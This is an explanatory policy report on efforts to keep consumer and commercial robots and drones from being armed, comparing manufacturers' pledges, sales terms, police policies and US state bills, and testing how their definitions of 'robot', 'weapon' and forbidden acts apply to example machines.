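# Pledges, laws and norms against arming consumer and commercial robots

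## Who arms civilian robots, and who can make rules about it

General-purpose robots are mobile machines that companies sell for many uses, such as inspection, research or delivery, and do not design as weapons. Many of them accept extra equipment, known as a payload, which can be a camera, a gas sensor, an arm or a gun. An armed robot is any ground robot or drone that carries, holds or is fitted with a weapon, whether a person or software controls it. Since 2015, private individuals, police officers and arms makers have put weapons on robots or drones. Manufacturers, city councils and state legislators have tried to forbid or limit this through public promises, clauses in sales contracts, police policy and criminal law. Most of the bills and policies so far are American, while many of the machines come from China.

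### The machines and their prices

A quadruped is a four-legged robot, often called a robot dog. The best known is Spot, from the Massachusetts company Boston Dynamics. It weighs 75 pounds, climbs stairs, opens doors and starts at around $100,000, according to *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing* (Kelly, 2025). Roughly 2,000 are in operation worldwide, most of them with industrial customers. The Chinese company Unitree lists its much cheaper Go2 quadruped at $2,800 before shipping. Unitree sold 33,294 quadrupeds from 2023 to 2025, and buyers outside China provided almost 44% of its main revenue in 2025, according to prospectus figures in China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). In November 2026 Unitree launched a collectible robot dog at 43,900 yuan (about $6,150) and took orders for 1,000 on the first day, according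 to Global Times' *Unitree’s first consumer-grade robotic dog priced at 43,900 yuan* (2026).

The market for humanoids, which have two legs and two arms, is much younger. Unitree's prospectus shows 5,632 sold in the same three years, and Unitree (2026) reported more than 5,500 deliveries in 2025 alone, so nearly all of them are recent. The small R1, which is 123 cm tall, costs $4,900 in Unitree's shop. In China, its starting price fell from 39,900 to 29,900 yuan in June 2026, according to Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026). The larger G1 starts at $13,500.

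Bomb-squad robots are older and mostly run on wheels or tracks. Kelly traces their use by American police to the 1980s and their wider spread to the early 2000s. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement recently paid the Canadian maker Icor Technology around $78,000 for one that can also release smoke. Some large police forces own PackBots, a military-grade model that iRobot developed. Many bomb-squad robots carry a disrupter, a device that breaks up a suspected bomb, so anyone writing a ban has to decide early whether a disrupter is a weapon.

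Drones are aircraft with no one aboard, flown by remote control or software. Some laws count them as robots and others treat them separately. A Massachusetts state trooper who operates the quadruped Spot told Kelly that a drone's battery lasts 20 to 30 minutes, while Spot's lasts about an hour and a half. Police departments increasingly run "drone as first responder" programmes, in which a drone reaches the scene of a call before officers do. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, expects many more such programmes, as the title of its *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country* (2026) indicates.

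### Private persons, police and armed forces

The best-known private case began in Clinton, Connecticut, on 10 July 2015, when Austin Haughwout, an 18-year-old student, posted a 14-second video called "Flying Gun". It showed a home-made drone hovering in the woods and firing a semiautomatic handgun four times. Nearly two million people had watched it by 21 July, according to *Gun-firing 'drone' built by US teen under investigation* (2015). Haughwout's father said that his son had worked with a university professor and had researched the laws first. Police said Haughwout had apparently broken no state laws, the television station ABC30 reported. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, opened an investigation under its rule against careless or reckless operation of a model aircraft, according to CBS News' *Connecticut Teen's Video Of Gun-Firing Drone Spurs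 Investigation*. Haughwout also released a video of another drone with a flamethrower. *FAA Takes “Flamethrower” Drone Owner to Court* (Reagan, 2016) reports that the agency took Haughwout and his father to court when they resisted its demand for documents.

Military Times described a July 2022 video of a Unitree quadruped, a robot anyone could order, firing a gun, reportedly the work of Alexander Atamanov, a Russian maker of hoverbikes. Anyone making rules for private individuals has to decide whether the offence begins when someone fits the weapon, when they fire it, or only when they threaten or hurt another person.

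Police officers already carry guns and may lawfully shoot in some circumstances, so a ban on possession does not settle when they may use force through a robot. An officer usually justifies a shooting by danger to the officer or to someone else, but a robot's operator may be in no danger, and somebody has to decide beforehand when force is still acceptable. In 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with explosives on a bomb-squad robot. ACLU of Florida, a civil-liberties group, later called this the country's first and only use of deadly force by robot. More than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada now use Spot, without weapons.

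Opponents of arming police robots fear that officers will shoot more readily at a figure on a screen than at a person in front of them. Policing Project, a police accountability group, makes this argument and also warns of misfires and hacking. It adds that the lack of rules also hurts supporters of armed police robots, because one botched use could turn the public against every police robot, including those that search for survivors. EFF's main argument is "mission creep", the drift of equipment from extreme cases into routine ones. Police use of drones gives this argument some support. Departments first justified drones by high-risk incidents, but an analysis EFF cites of the programme in Chula Vista, California, found that they often flew to low-risk calls about loud music, mental health or homeless people. Those drones were unarmed, so the example is evidence about how often police use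 a machine, and only indirectly about how much force they would use with it.

Armed forces may arm robots under their own law, and no civilian rule discussed here would stop them. They matter here because they buy from the same industry as civilian customers. On 11 October 2021, the gun maker SWORD Defense Systems showed a rifle mounted on a quadruped at the annual trade show of the Association of the United States Army in Washington. The robot came from the American company Ghost Robotics, and SWORD Defense (2021) said the weapon was intended specifically for military use. The War Zone's *Robot Dogs Now Have Assault Rifles Mounted On Their Backs* brought the news to a wider audience. Ghost Robotics broke no promise, because it had made none. A company with civilian and military customers and a reputation for restraint is in a harder position. Adam Bry, the chief executive of the drone maker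 Skydio, said in 2026 that the company had been wrong to let people think it would stop the military from arming its drones, and that such bans were "ultimately misguided". EFF took this to mean that Skydio would place no limits on any customer, including police. EFF's reading goes further than Bry's remark, which answered a question about the military, but Skydio does supply whole fleets to American police.

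### Four instruments, from weakest to strongest

| Instrument | Who is bound | Who enforces it | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | The companies that sign | Nobody, as such | Reputation |
| Use restriction in a sale, lease or licence | The customer who agrees to it | The seller, if necessary in court | Loss of the licence; perhaps damages |
| Police or city policy | One police department | Its chief, the city council or an oversight body | Discipline, or loss of permission to use the robot |
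| Criminal statute | Everyone in the territory, apart from exempt groups | Police, prosecutors and courts | Anything from a fine to years in prison |

A company can make or drop a pledge quickly because it needs nobody's consent. Six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics and Unitree, signed the best-known pledge, an open letter, in 2022, but Ghost Robotics did not. *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots* (Crowe, 2022) reprints the letter in full.

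A use restriction is a promise made by the buyer. When Boston Dynamics began selling Spot online in June 2020, for just under $75,000, buyers had to agree not to arm it or intentionally use it as a weapon, according to CBS News' *Dog-Like Robot 'Spot' From Boston Dynamics Now On Sale* (2020). The company says it will revoke the licence of a customer who does. But the terms of sale from Boston Dynamics (2020) define the customer as the person or entity on the sales order, so someone who later buys the robot second-hand or steals it has not agreed to the restriction. Other sellers ask for less. Unitree's product page for the G1 calls the humanoid a civilian robot and "kindly" requests that users make no dangerous modifications. This is not a condition of sale, although the page also refers buyers to further terms elsewhere.

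Police policy can change within days. In November 2022 San Francisco's supervisors, the city's legislature, approved deadly force by police robots in extreme situations, then reversed the decision about a week later, according to The Verge Today's *Illinois drone weapons facial recognition law*. EFF had campaigned against the proposal. The Robot Report described the ban that followed as temporary. A local law can be more durable because a police department cannot rewrite it by itself. Two New York City council members proposed such a law in March 2021, and Human Rights Watch's *Don’t Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) recommended it as a model for other places.

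Criminal laws apply even to people who have signed no contract, but legislators disagree widely about whom to cover and how severely to punish them. California's AB 2681 would have made it an infraction, the mildest class of offence, to make, modify, sell, transfer or operate an armed robot. It had no exemption for police, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, according to POLICE Magazine's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Prohibit Police Use of Weaponized Drones* (2024). The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444* would put a first offender in custody for at least 18 months. The state's House passed it by 155 votes to 1 in May 2026, according to Athol Daily News (2026), and the law firm Mintz (2026) said it was still under review as of June. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* compares a New York bill aimed at civilians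 with a Montana bill that would also cover local police.

Statutes against armed police drones are older than any of these bills. The Verge Today noted that by 2017 seven states had forbidden their police to fly armed drones: Maine, Nevada, North Carolina, Oregon, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Florida followed later that year. Guariglia (2026) writes in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, published by EFF, that people across the United States are finding no laws that protect them from armed police drones and robots. That claim is too broad for those eight states, at least for drones.

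### Timeline, 2015 to 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2015 | Haughwout posts the video of a drone firing a handgun | *Gun-firing 'drone' built by US teen under investigation* |
| June 2016 | The FAA's court case against Haughwout over documents becomes public | Reagan |
| 2016 | Dallas police kill a gunman with a bomb-squad robot | ACLU of Florida |
| 2017 | Florida becomes at least the eighth state to bar armed police drones | The Verge Today |
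| June 2020 | Boston Dynamics sells Spot online on condition that buyers do not arm it | CBS News |
| 18 March 2021 | New York City council members propose a ban on armed police robots | Human Rights Watch |
| 11 October 2021 | SWORD Defense shows a rifle on a Ghost Robotics quadruped | SWORD Defense |
| July 2022 | A video shows a Unitree quadruped firing a gun | Military Times |
| October 2022 | Six robot makers publish their open letter | Crowe |
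| Late 2022 | San Francisco approves deadly police robots, then reverses | The Verge Today |
| 2023 | Massachusetts legislators file a bill that Boston Dynamics helped to develop | The Robot Report |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes AB 2681 | POLICE Magazine |
| 2025 | New York and Montana legislators propose bans | Popular Science |
| May 2026 | The Massachusetts House passes H.5444 | Athol Daily News |
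| 2026 | Skydio's chief executive disowns limits on military arming | EFF |
| Autumn 2026 | Schools in Georgia and Florida are due to test drones that can shoot irritants | EFF |
| 30 November 2026 | EFF publishes four demands for bills on armed police drones and robots | Guariglia |

### The worry and the doubt

Robot makers, civil-liberties groups and many legislators worry that an armed robot lets a person use force from a distance, cheaply and perhaps anonymously. The six companies stressed in their letter that the new machines are widely available and can reach places where people live and work that earlier robots could not. Falling prices support the concern about cost, but it is less certain that users would be hard to trace. A buyer in Unitree's online shop has to leave a telephone number and an email address for customs, which gives investigators somewhere to start, though a second-hand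 robot or a home-made drone like Haughwout's may leave no such record. The known cases are little evidence of how hard tracing would be, because people like Haughwout published their videos themselves.

The main objection to new laws is that existing ones may be enough. Michael Day, who introduced the Massachusetts bill on the House floor, cited two plots in support of it: a Tennessee man prepared to attack an electricity substation with a drone bomb in 2024, and an Arizona teenager planned to explode one at a Phoenix pride parade. The authorities used existing laws to intervene before either attack, and a court used them to send the teenager to prison. In Connecticut in 2015, however, police watched a drone fire a handgun and apparently could not name a state law against it. A sceptic can reply that nobody was hurt and that the FAA had a rule to apply. The objection is weaker for police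 use of armed robots, because weapons laws commonly exempt officers on duty.

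## Define the robot, the weapon and the forbidden act

A rule against armed robots applies only when the machine counts as a robot, the thing on it counts as a weapon, and somebody has done one of the forbidden acts. The American bills share much of their wording, and Boston Dynamics promoted them in Massachusetts and California. But they differ in single words, and one word can exempt an armed machine from the rule or bring a farm tool under it.

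### The robot

H.5444, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), defines a "robotic device" as a device that is "capable of locomotion, navigation, movement or flight" and that operates at a distance from its operator or supervisor, on commands, sensor data or both. The definition sets no minimum size or intelligence, so it covers both remote-controlled toy cars and autonomous humanoids. It also sets no minimum distance, but it excludes machines that the operator rides or wears, such as powered exoskeletons.

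Whether the machine has to travel depends on how "movement" is read. A motorized gun mount bolted to a table turns and tilts but stays in place. A prosecutor could argue that turning is enough, because "movement" would otherwise add nothing to "locomotion". The defence could reply that the neighbouring words all concern travel. In a similar case, according to ZME Science, a hobbyist known as STS 3D built an AI-assisted rifle, and OpenAI cut off the hobbyist's access to ChatGPT after the videos spread.

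The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the executive law* (2021), a bill on police robots, defined a robot as an artificial object or system that to some degree "senses, processes and acts" under computer or remote control. It did not require the robot to move, so the definition covers the gun mount but also a smart thermostat. Adding "whether or not it can travel" to the Massachusetts wording would be a smaller fix.

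All these bills cover drones, but not all define them separately from other robots. New York's Responsible Robotics Act, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2025), limits a "robotic device" to "movement on the ground" and defines "uncrewed aircraft" separately. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #248 to H4789*, proposed in 2024, separates them in the same way. California's AB 2681 also began with two definitions, but legislators combined them in April 2024 by including drones in "robotic device", as the marked-up text in the California Legislature's *Weapons* (2024) shows.

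A single definition avoids three problems that the New York drafters created by defining drones and robotic devices separately. Drafters who use two definitions have to name both machines in every later clause, and the New York drafters sometimes named only one. Their clause requiring police to get a warrant covers robotic devices but not drones. Their exemption for defence contractors applies only to companies with a contract for a "robotic device", which a company that makes only drones would not have. Neither definition covers a remote-controlled boat, because it is not an aircraft and does not move on the ground.

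The open letter that six robot makers issued in 2022, carried in full by Business Wire's *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022), concerns "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots", a phrase the companies never defined. It plainly fits quadrupeds and humanoids, but it is less clear whether a wheeled delivery robot has advanced mobility, or whether a robot sold only to industrial inspectors is general-purpose. A vague pledge exposes nobody to criminal punishment, but outsiders will struggle to show that a company has broken it. A list of the models covered would let them check.

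### The weapon

H.5444 defines a weapon as anything "designed to threaten or cause death, incapacitation or physical injury to a person". Its examples are firearms, explosive devices, weaponized lasers, kinetic impact projectiles (such as rubber bullets), and chemical agents or irritants. The word "designed" makes the definition depend on the maker's purpose, whatever the user does with the object. A kitchen knife is made for cooking, so on a literal reading it is not a weapon even when someone tapes it to a drone and flies it at someone. The advantage is that companies selling cameras or grippers know their products will not count as weapons because of how customers use them.

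The best test of the word "weapon" is Thermonator, a quadruped with a flamethrower on its back, sold by the Ohio company Throwflame. It costs $9,420 and shoots a 30-foot (9 m) stream of fire, according to The War Zone's *Meet The Flamethrowing Robodog Named Thermonator*. Throwflame advertises it for wildfire control, farming, conservation, snow and ice removal, and special effects. Unitree, which signed the 2022 letter, makes the robot underneath. New Atlas identified it as a Go2, while Gizmodo Australia took it for the Go1 and attributed the choice to Boston Dynamics' strict terms for Spot. Throwflame maintains that flamethrowers are unregulated tools, according to HotHardware's *A Flame Throwing Robot Dog Is Now Available In The US*, but Maryland requires owners to hold a federal firearms licence, according to Denver7's *Meet Thermonator, a robotic dog equipped with a flamethrower*.

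Thermonator is a tool if its advertised uses determine how it is classified. But a prosecutor could point out that Throwflame's website also offers bulk discounts, above images of the US military service branches, as The War Zone noted. The jury would then have to infer the designer's purpose from marketing, and a more cautious seller's marketing would contain less evidence of that purpose.

Massachusetts legislators have made this case harder to prosecute. S.1208 (the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to ensure the responsible use of advanced robotic technologies* (2025)) and its House companion, H.1978, both filed in January 2025, listed flamethrowers. The Judiciary Committee's version of October 2025, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2025), left them out, and H.5444 does not restore them. The list is open, so a flamethrower can still qualify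 under the general test, but a defence lawyer could argue that legislators removed the word because they meant to exclude the device. The omission is odd, because Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026) cites the sale of flamethrower-equipped robots to illustrate the risks behind the bill.

California legislators did the reverse. In the final text of AB 2681, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws and bills as *California AB 2681 (Weapons Robotic Devices 2024)* (2024), they added flamethrowers to the list of weapons but narrowed the general test from "designed" to "specifically designed" and from "physical injury" to "great bodily injury". Thermonator's flamethrower is therefore on the list, but the robot hardly looks specifically designed to hurt people.

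Such lists leave it unclear whether a listed device always counts as a weapon, or counts only if its designer meant it for use against people. The second reading fits the grammar better, because "including" introduces examples of devices that already meet the test. That reading excludes mining charges, which seems right, but it also excludes rifles made for shooting deer, which legislators cannot have intended.

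A later California bill, SB 93, came closer to a solution before it failed. The California Legislature's *Weapons* (2025) covers "a firearm or other deadly weapon" regardless of design and applies a design test only to devices that incapacitate, such as stun guns. Courts have often treated ordinary objects as deadly weapons when someone used them to kill or maim, so this wording might cover the kitchen knife too.

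A weapon can also be defined by what it physically does. California's *Health and Safety Code section 12750* defines a "flamethrowing device" as a transportable device that its maker designed or intended to throw burning liquid at least 10 feet (3 m), whether or not anyone meant to hurt people. A fire artist who checked this reading with the State Fire Marshal's office wrote in *It’s Not a Flame Thrower* that it would not affect 99% of the fire arts community. But sellers can design products to stay under such a limit, and a nine-foot flame can still burn a bystander. Denver7 reports that Throwflame sends Californian customers a smaller nozzle.

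The word "threaten" could extend a ban to replica guns that cannot fire, since they may well be designed to frighten people. Drafters may not have intended this. If the aim is to stop people from terrorizing others with a fake, a ban on threatening someone with a robot does that more directly, without covering theatre props.

### "Equipped or mounted"

The bills describe an armed robot as one "equipped or mounted with a weapon". "Mounted" suggests bolts or a bracket. "Equipped" is wider, since people also say a soldier is equipped with the rifle in his hands, so it probably covers a humanoid holding a pistol. PC Gamer's *YouTube channel discovers a good use case for AI-powered robots* describes a video in which ChatGPT controlled a humanoid, apparently a Unitree G1, that could pull a trigger. The phrase "attachment of weaponry" in the companies' 2022 letter fits a handheld weapon less well.

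Researchers at Texas A&M University have built a robot that falls between holding a device and having one mounted on it. They put a Unitree arm on a Spot, and the arm grips a propane flamethrower that heats weeds until they stop growing, according to Vision Systems Design's *Weed Control System Uses Robotic Dog, Machine Vision, and Flamethrower* (2024). In five trials on sunflower, ragweed and melon plants, its average precision in targeting weeds was 94.4%. One of the researchers works for Boston Dynamics. The robot is surely "equipped" with the torch, so a ban on equipping robots with weapons would cover this project unless its definition of a weapon excludes the torch.

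An overly broad reading of "equipped" would include a courier robot with a boxed handgun inside, or a police robot that carries away a suspect's rifle. A drafter can exclude both by writing "carries, holds or is fitted with a weapon in such a way that the robot can use it".

The phrase does not cover a drone that someone flies into a person, because there is no separate weapon. A second ban in H.5444 requires no weapon. It forbids knowingly using a robot to threaten a crime, criminally harass someone or physically restrain them, but it does not mention striking someone. "Physically restrain" might cover a care robot that keeps a confused patient from climbing out of bed.

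### The forbidden acts and "knowingly"

| Text | Forbidden acts | Where "knowingly" appears |
|---|---|---|
| H.5444, Massachusetts, 2026 | Manufacture, modify, sell, transfer, possess, operate | In the ban itself |
| S.1208, Massachusetts, 2025 | The same six | Only in the sentence on punishment |
| AB 2681, California, final text of 2024 | Manufacture, modify, sell, transfer, operate | Nowhere |
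| SB 93, California, 2025 | Operate | Nowhere |
| Responsible Robotics Act, New York, 2025 | Manufacture, modify, sell, transfer, equip, use, operate | Only in the sentence on the civil penalty |

The word "possess" makes the biggest practical difference. If police find a quadruped with a rifle on its back in a garage, the owner has broken the Massachusetts rule. Under the California and New York texts, someone would have to prove that the owner built, altered or used it. SB 93 would have applied only once someone operated an armed robot, so people could still have built and sold them.

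The lists also share a grammatical flaw. The object of every verb is a robot that already has a weapon, so "modify" literally means altering an armed robot, and New York's "equip" means equipping a robot that is already equipped. Most judges would probably overlook the flaw because the purpose is obvious, and they might call fitting the gun "manufacture". But criminal courts tend to resolve real doubt in the defendant's favour. A short fix would be to make it an offence "to fit a weapon to a robotic device". The flaw matters less in H.5444, because whoever fits the gun usually also possesses the armed robot.

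None of the five lists covers a trader who sells a robot and a matching gun bracket separately. California's law on machine guns offers a model. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *Weapons* (2024) summarizes the law's definition as including parts intended "solely and exclusively" for converting a weapon into a machine gun. That restriction would matter for robots too, because Throwflame attaches its flamethrower with a standard rail that also takes lights and lasers, and a ban on such rails would affect many harmless payloads.

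The weapons ban in S.1208 applies to any person "whether or not acting under color of law" (with or without official authority). H.5444 drops these words from the weapons ban but keeps them in the ban on threats, harassment and restraint. Police are probably still "persons" under the weapons ban, because a separate clause permitting them certain uses would otherwise be pointless, but restoring the phrase would settle the question.

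"Knowingly" protects people who do not know what they have, such as a carrier who transports a sealed crate or the buyer of a second-hand drone with a spray canister inside. The extent of the protection depends on where the word appears in the bill. Under S.1208, the unknowing buyer could not go to prison but would still have broken the law, and an injured person could sue over the violation. H.5444 puts "knowingly" in the ban itself, so the same buyer would not have broken the law and could not be sued for a violation. The final text of AB 2681 dropped the word, so even an unknowing buyer who flew the drone would have committed an infraction. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety had pointed out that people charged with infractions have no right to a lawyer or a jury.

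A "knowingly" requirement also wouldn't protect a farmer who burns weeds with a robot, because the farmer knows what the robot carries but means no harm. Requiring intent to injure would protect the farmer, but police could then do little until an owner revealed a plan. California's law on bombs and similar "destructive devices" avoids this choice with graded offences for possession alone, reckless or malicious possession in a public place, and possession with intent to injure or terrify.

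### Eleven machines under three definitions

No court has applied these three texts, so the entries below are interpretations of their plain wording. They assume that a private person operates the machine, and they ignore all exemptions.

| Machine | H.5444 | AB 2681, final | New York | Words that decide or cause doubt | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flamethrower quadruped sold for clearing land | Doubtful | Doubtful | Probably covered | "Designed"; "specifically designed" | Cover any flame over a set length, whatever its purpose |
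| Quadruped with a weeding torch | Probably not | Probably not | Doubtful | "Flamethrowers" in the New York list | The same length limit |
| Fixed motorized gun mount | Probably covered | Doubtful | Doubtful | "Movement"; in New York, "on the ground" | Add "whether or not it can travel" |
| Humanoid holding a pistol | Probably covered | Probably covered | Probably covered | "Equipped" | "Carries, holds or is fitted with" |
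| Pepper-spray drone | Covered | Covered | Covered | "Irritants" | None needed |
| Crop-spraying drone | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | "Chemical agents" | Add "intended for use on people" |
| Drone that rams people | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | "Equipped or mounted" | A separate offence of striking a person with a robot |
| Drone carrying a kitchen knife | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | "Designed" | Add "or used to injure" |
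| Bomb-squad robot with a disrupter | Doubtful | Doubtful | Probably not | "Disrupter technology", undefined in two texts | Define it and state whether it is a weapon |
| Film robot with a blank-firing gun | Probably covered | Probably covered | Probably covered | "Firearms"; "threaten" | A clause on props that includes operating the robot |
| Paintball robot | Doubtful | Probably not | Doubtful | "Kinetic impact projectiles"; "physical injury" | Set a limit on the projectile's energy |

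The word "disrupter" shows why drafters should define every technical term. The New York bill defines disrupter technology as devices designed to help dispose of explosives, which separates it from weapons meant for people. H.5444 uses the phrase "weapon or disrupter technology" without defining it. The "or" suggests that a disrupter is not a weapon, but a court could also class one as an explosive device. Police could then still possess and operate the robot for bomb disposal, but the company that sold it to them might have committed an offence, because the clause for police does not mention selling.

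California legislators added a clause on props to AB 2681. In the final text, the clause covers making, transporting, possessing, selling and renting blank-firing guns, but not operating a robot that carries one, which is what a film crew would do. SB 93 fixed this omission by covering "the operation of a blank-firing weapon".

### Broad or narrow wording

Supporters of broad wording fear that people will arm robots with whatever weapons a list leaves out. The videos that alarmed legislators showed men fitting guns, flamethrowers and grenades to robots they had bought, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Weapons* (2024). A law that named only guns would not have covered the flamethrowers or grenades. Akilah Weber, who introduced AB 2681, also wanted a plain public message because she feared that such videos might persuade viewers that arming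 a robot was acceptable. A simple ban is easier to publicize than one full of technical limits. The ACLU of Massachusetts' *Responsible Robotics Act* (2024) states the general aim that robots should help people and never hurt them.

The first argument for narrow wording is fair notice, meaning that people should be able to tell before they act whether they are committing a crime. This matters especially when even a first conviction means custody, as in H.5444. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety warned that AB 2681 might forbid "beneficial, or at least harmless, conduct". Its example was BattleBots, a contest in which remote-controlled robots, some with flamethrowers, have fought each other since 1999. Legislators then added a clause for robot competitions.

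A competitor who commented on the New York bill raised the same problem there. Fighting robots are built to wreck other robots, but some carry flamethrowers or fire projectiles, and both are on the bill's list. The competitor added that many of the more than 1,500 robots that have fought in a Connecticut league since 2018 travelled there through New York. The bill does not forbid possessing or transporting an armed robot, but fighting with one at the University at Buffalo would count as using it, which it does forbid. A broad bill can also lose support. Governor Newsom said he vetoed AB 2681 because police would lose useful robots (Newsom, 2024, *AB 2681 Veto Message*).

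The two sides disagree more about the definition of "weapon" than about the definition of "robot". A broad definition of "robot" does little harm, because the weapons ban doesn't apply to unarmed machines, and it avoids arguments about whether boats and gun mounts count. The definition of "weapon" is the one that puts farmers, artists and researchers at risk, and a drafter can split it into two categories. Firearms, bombs and long-range flamethrowers can always count as weapons, with measurable limits where possible. Everything else, from kitchen knives to weeding torches, can count only when someone uses it, or plainly intends to use it, against a person. The drawback is that police could not act against a robot carrying a torch until its owner had shown an intent to use the torch against someone.

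## Write or judge a manufacturer's pledge

A company doesn't have to wait for legislators to agree on what a weapon is before it promises not to arm its robots. Six companies made that promise in the open letter of 6 October 2022, which has fewer than 500 words. Soldiers from two countries have since put weapons on robots made by Unitree, one of the six, so the promises can now be compared with what happened.

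### Who signed, and why

Boston Dynamics, Unitree and four other companies signed the pledge. Agility Robotics makes a humanoid for warehouses, ANYbotics is a Swiss maker of four-legged inspection robots, Clearpath Robotics is a Canadian company that sells mostly wheeled robots to researchers, and Open Robotics maintains free software that many robots run on. Boston Dynamics says it led the coalition, and Open Robotics says it co-wrote the text after a year of discussion with other companies. *6 robot makers just promised not to weaponize their tech* (Ventresca, 2022) points out that Tesla had shown a prototype humanoid a week earlier but did not sign.

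The signatories argued mainly from public trust. Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) reports that Robert Playter, then the company's chief executive, said society would not broadly accept robots unless people could trust them, and that this required laws against misuse. The company had a commercial reason to worry, since the New York Police Department had cancelled a $94,000 lease of an unarmed Spot robot in 2021 after a public outcry. Such self-interest makes a pledge more credible as long as most of a company's revenue comes from civilian customers who dislike armed robots, but it becomes a reason for doubt once armed forces offer to buy in quantity.

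None of this meant refusing to work with soldiers or police. Boston Dynamics won a nearly $10 million contract from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in 2012, and it still offers Spot to police and armed forces for jobs such as inspecting unexploded bombs.

### What each promise commits the companies to

The companies first promise that they "will not weaponize" their advanced-mobility general-purpose robots or the software they develop for advanced robotics. Their stated concern covers remotely controlled robots as well as autonomous ones, so it is broader than the usual campaign against "killer robots". But a signatory could design a new quadruped to carry a gun and argue that it was never a general-purpose robot. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, welcomed the letter but made a similar criticism. In its *Robotics industry takes a stand*,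 Catherine Connolly wrote that the companies could still work with armed forces or police on other kinds of robots.

Connolly's example was Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics. Another Hyundai company, Hyundai Rotem, was developing a legged "defense robot" with unmanned weapons for counter-terrorism. Its press release also described a different military robot, with legs and wheels, as based on Spot. Boston Dynamics had made no promises for its owner or sister companies. But if its designs ended up in an armed machine, it would have to explain why that was not "support", which the letter also rules out. A subsidiary's pledge should state whether it binds the whole group.

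The signatories did not define "support". Selling a robot to someone who has announced a plan to arm it surely counts, and repairing a robot that already carries a gun probably does. Routine software updates sent to every robot, including armed ones, may not. Later in the letter, the companies call on everyone else in robotics not to "build, authorize, support, or enable" the attachment of weapons, which goes further than their own pledge. "Enable" could cover a sale to a buyer whose plans the seller never asked about. Kharon, an American company that sells data on business risks, quotes the signatories as promising not to "enable others", but they used "enable" only in their appeal to the rest of the industry.

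The promise to vet customers begins with "when possible". The companies did not explain when a review would be impossible, what they would do about a worrying answer, or whether they would check again after the sale. Boston Dynamics says that it discusses intended uses with prospective customers and keeps in touch with them afterwards. That is realistic for a company with roughly 2,000 expensive robots in operation. Unitree sold more than 18,000 quadrupeds in 2025, as Michael Martina of Reuters reported in August 2026, and many of them cost a few thousand dollars or less. In the United States it sells through distributors and on Amazon. A review of intended uses also needs a definite application to examine, but Elad Inbar, whose Texas company RobotLab is one of the distributors, told The Wire China that most customers buy Unitree's robots for research because "there is no set use case".

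A pledge to check buyers "when possible" gives the most leeway to the company whose robots are easiest to obtain. A drafter could replace that phrase with a rule for each type of sale. The company would check every university, government body and bulk buyer, and require its distributors to do the same. For single sales to consumers, where individual checks cost too much, it could rely on a contractual ban on weapons and refuse repairs and updates to anyone who breaks it.

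The companies also pledged to "explore" technological features that might reduce the risk. They set no date and promised no result, so they could keep the pledge by holding one meeting on the subject. A more useful pledge would name a feature to test and a date for publishing the findings. Even a negative finding would help legislators deciding whether to require such features.

The letter does not cover changes of ownership. Two companies that had not signed it later bought all or part of a signatory. Rockwell Automation bought Clearpath in 2023, and a company owned by Alphabet, Google's parent, bought the commercial arm of Open Robotics within months of the signing.

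### Whether governments are exempt

The hardest sentence in the letter comes right after the promises, where the companies say they are "not taking issue with existing technologies" that nations and their agencies use to defend themselves and uphold their laws.

On a narrow reading, the signatories are only declining to criticize tanks, missiles and other equipment that governments already have, and their promise not to arm their own robots applies whoever the customer is. The word "existing" supports this reading, because armed quadrupeds had barely moved beyond trade shows in 2022. So does Boston Dynamics' practice of selling to armed forces and police while forbidding all customers to use its robots as weapons.

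Read broadly, the sentence exempts governments. Ventresca, a journalist reading in good faith, understood it that way and wrote that the companies still saw a use for armed robots, just not in the hands of private citizens and companies. A sales department under pressure can read it as an exemption too.

Which reading is right determines whether the pledge applies to a Unitree robot that a Chinese soldier has armed with a rifle. The narrow reading fits the text better. Unitree's public defence has been that its robots are civilian and that other people armed them, and it has not relied on the broad reading. Adding a sentence such as "This pledge also applies to robots we sell to armed forces and police" would have removed the doubt. A drafter who wants to let bomb squads keep their disrupters would need to add a named exception for them.

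### Unitree's record from 2022 to 2026

Two incidents came before the letter. In July 2022, a video showed a Unitree quadruped firing a gun. In August, the Russian news agency RIA Novosti showed a robot with a rocket launcher at Army-2022, an arms fair near Moscow sponsored by Russia's defence ministry. The robot wore a black cover but looked very like Unitree's Go1. Chen Li, a co-founder of Unitree, replied that all the company's products were for civilians and that it supported no military applications, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese robotic dog maker Unitree distances itself from Russian report*. The company said that it could not trace the robot's origin, and blamed resellers. Neither incident breached the letter, because Unitree had not yet signed it. But by October the company knew that resellers were a weak point, and the letter contains no promise about them.

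Two months after the signing, North University of China, which has long done weapons research, bought Unitree equipment for "weapon science and technology", according to purchase documents that Kharon found. The phrase may simply name an academic subject rather than a plan to arm a robot. A bipartisan committee of the US House of Representatives cites what appears to be the same purchase, under a notice about building up the discipline of "Ordnance Science and Technology" (House Select Committee on the CCP (2025)). Even so, anyone carefully reviewing the university's intended application would have had to ask whether it planned to arm a robot.

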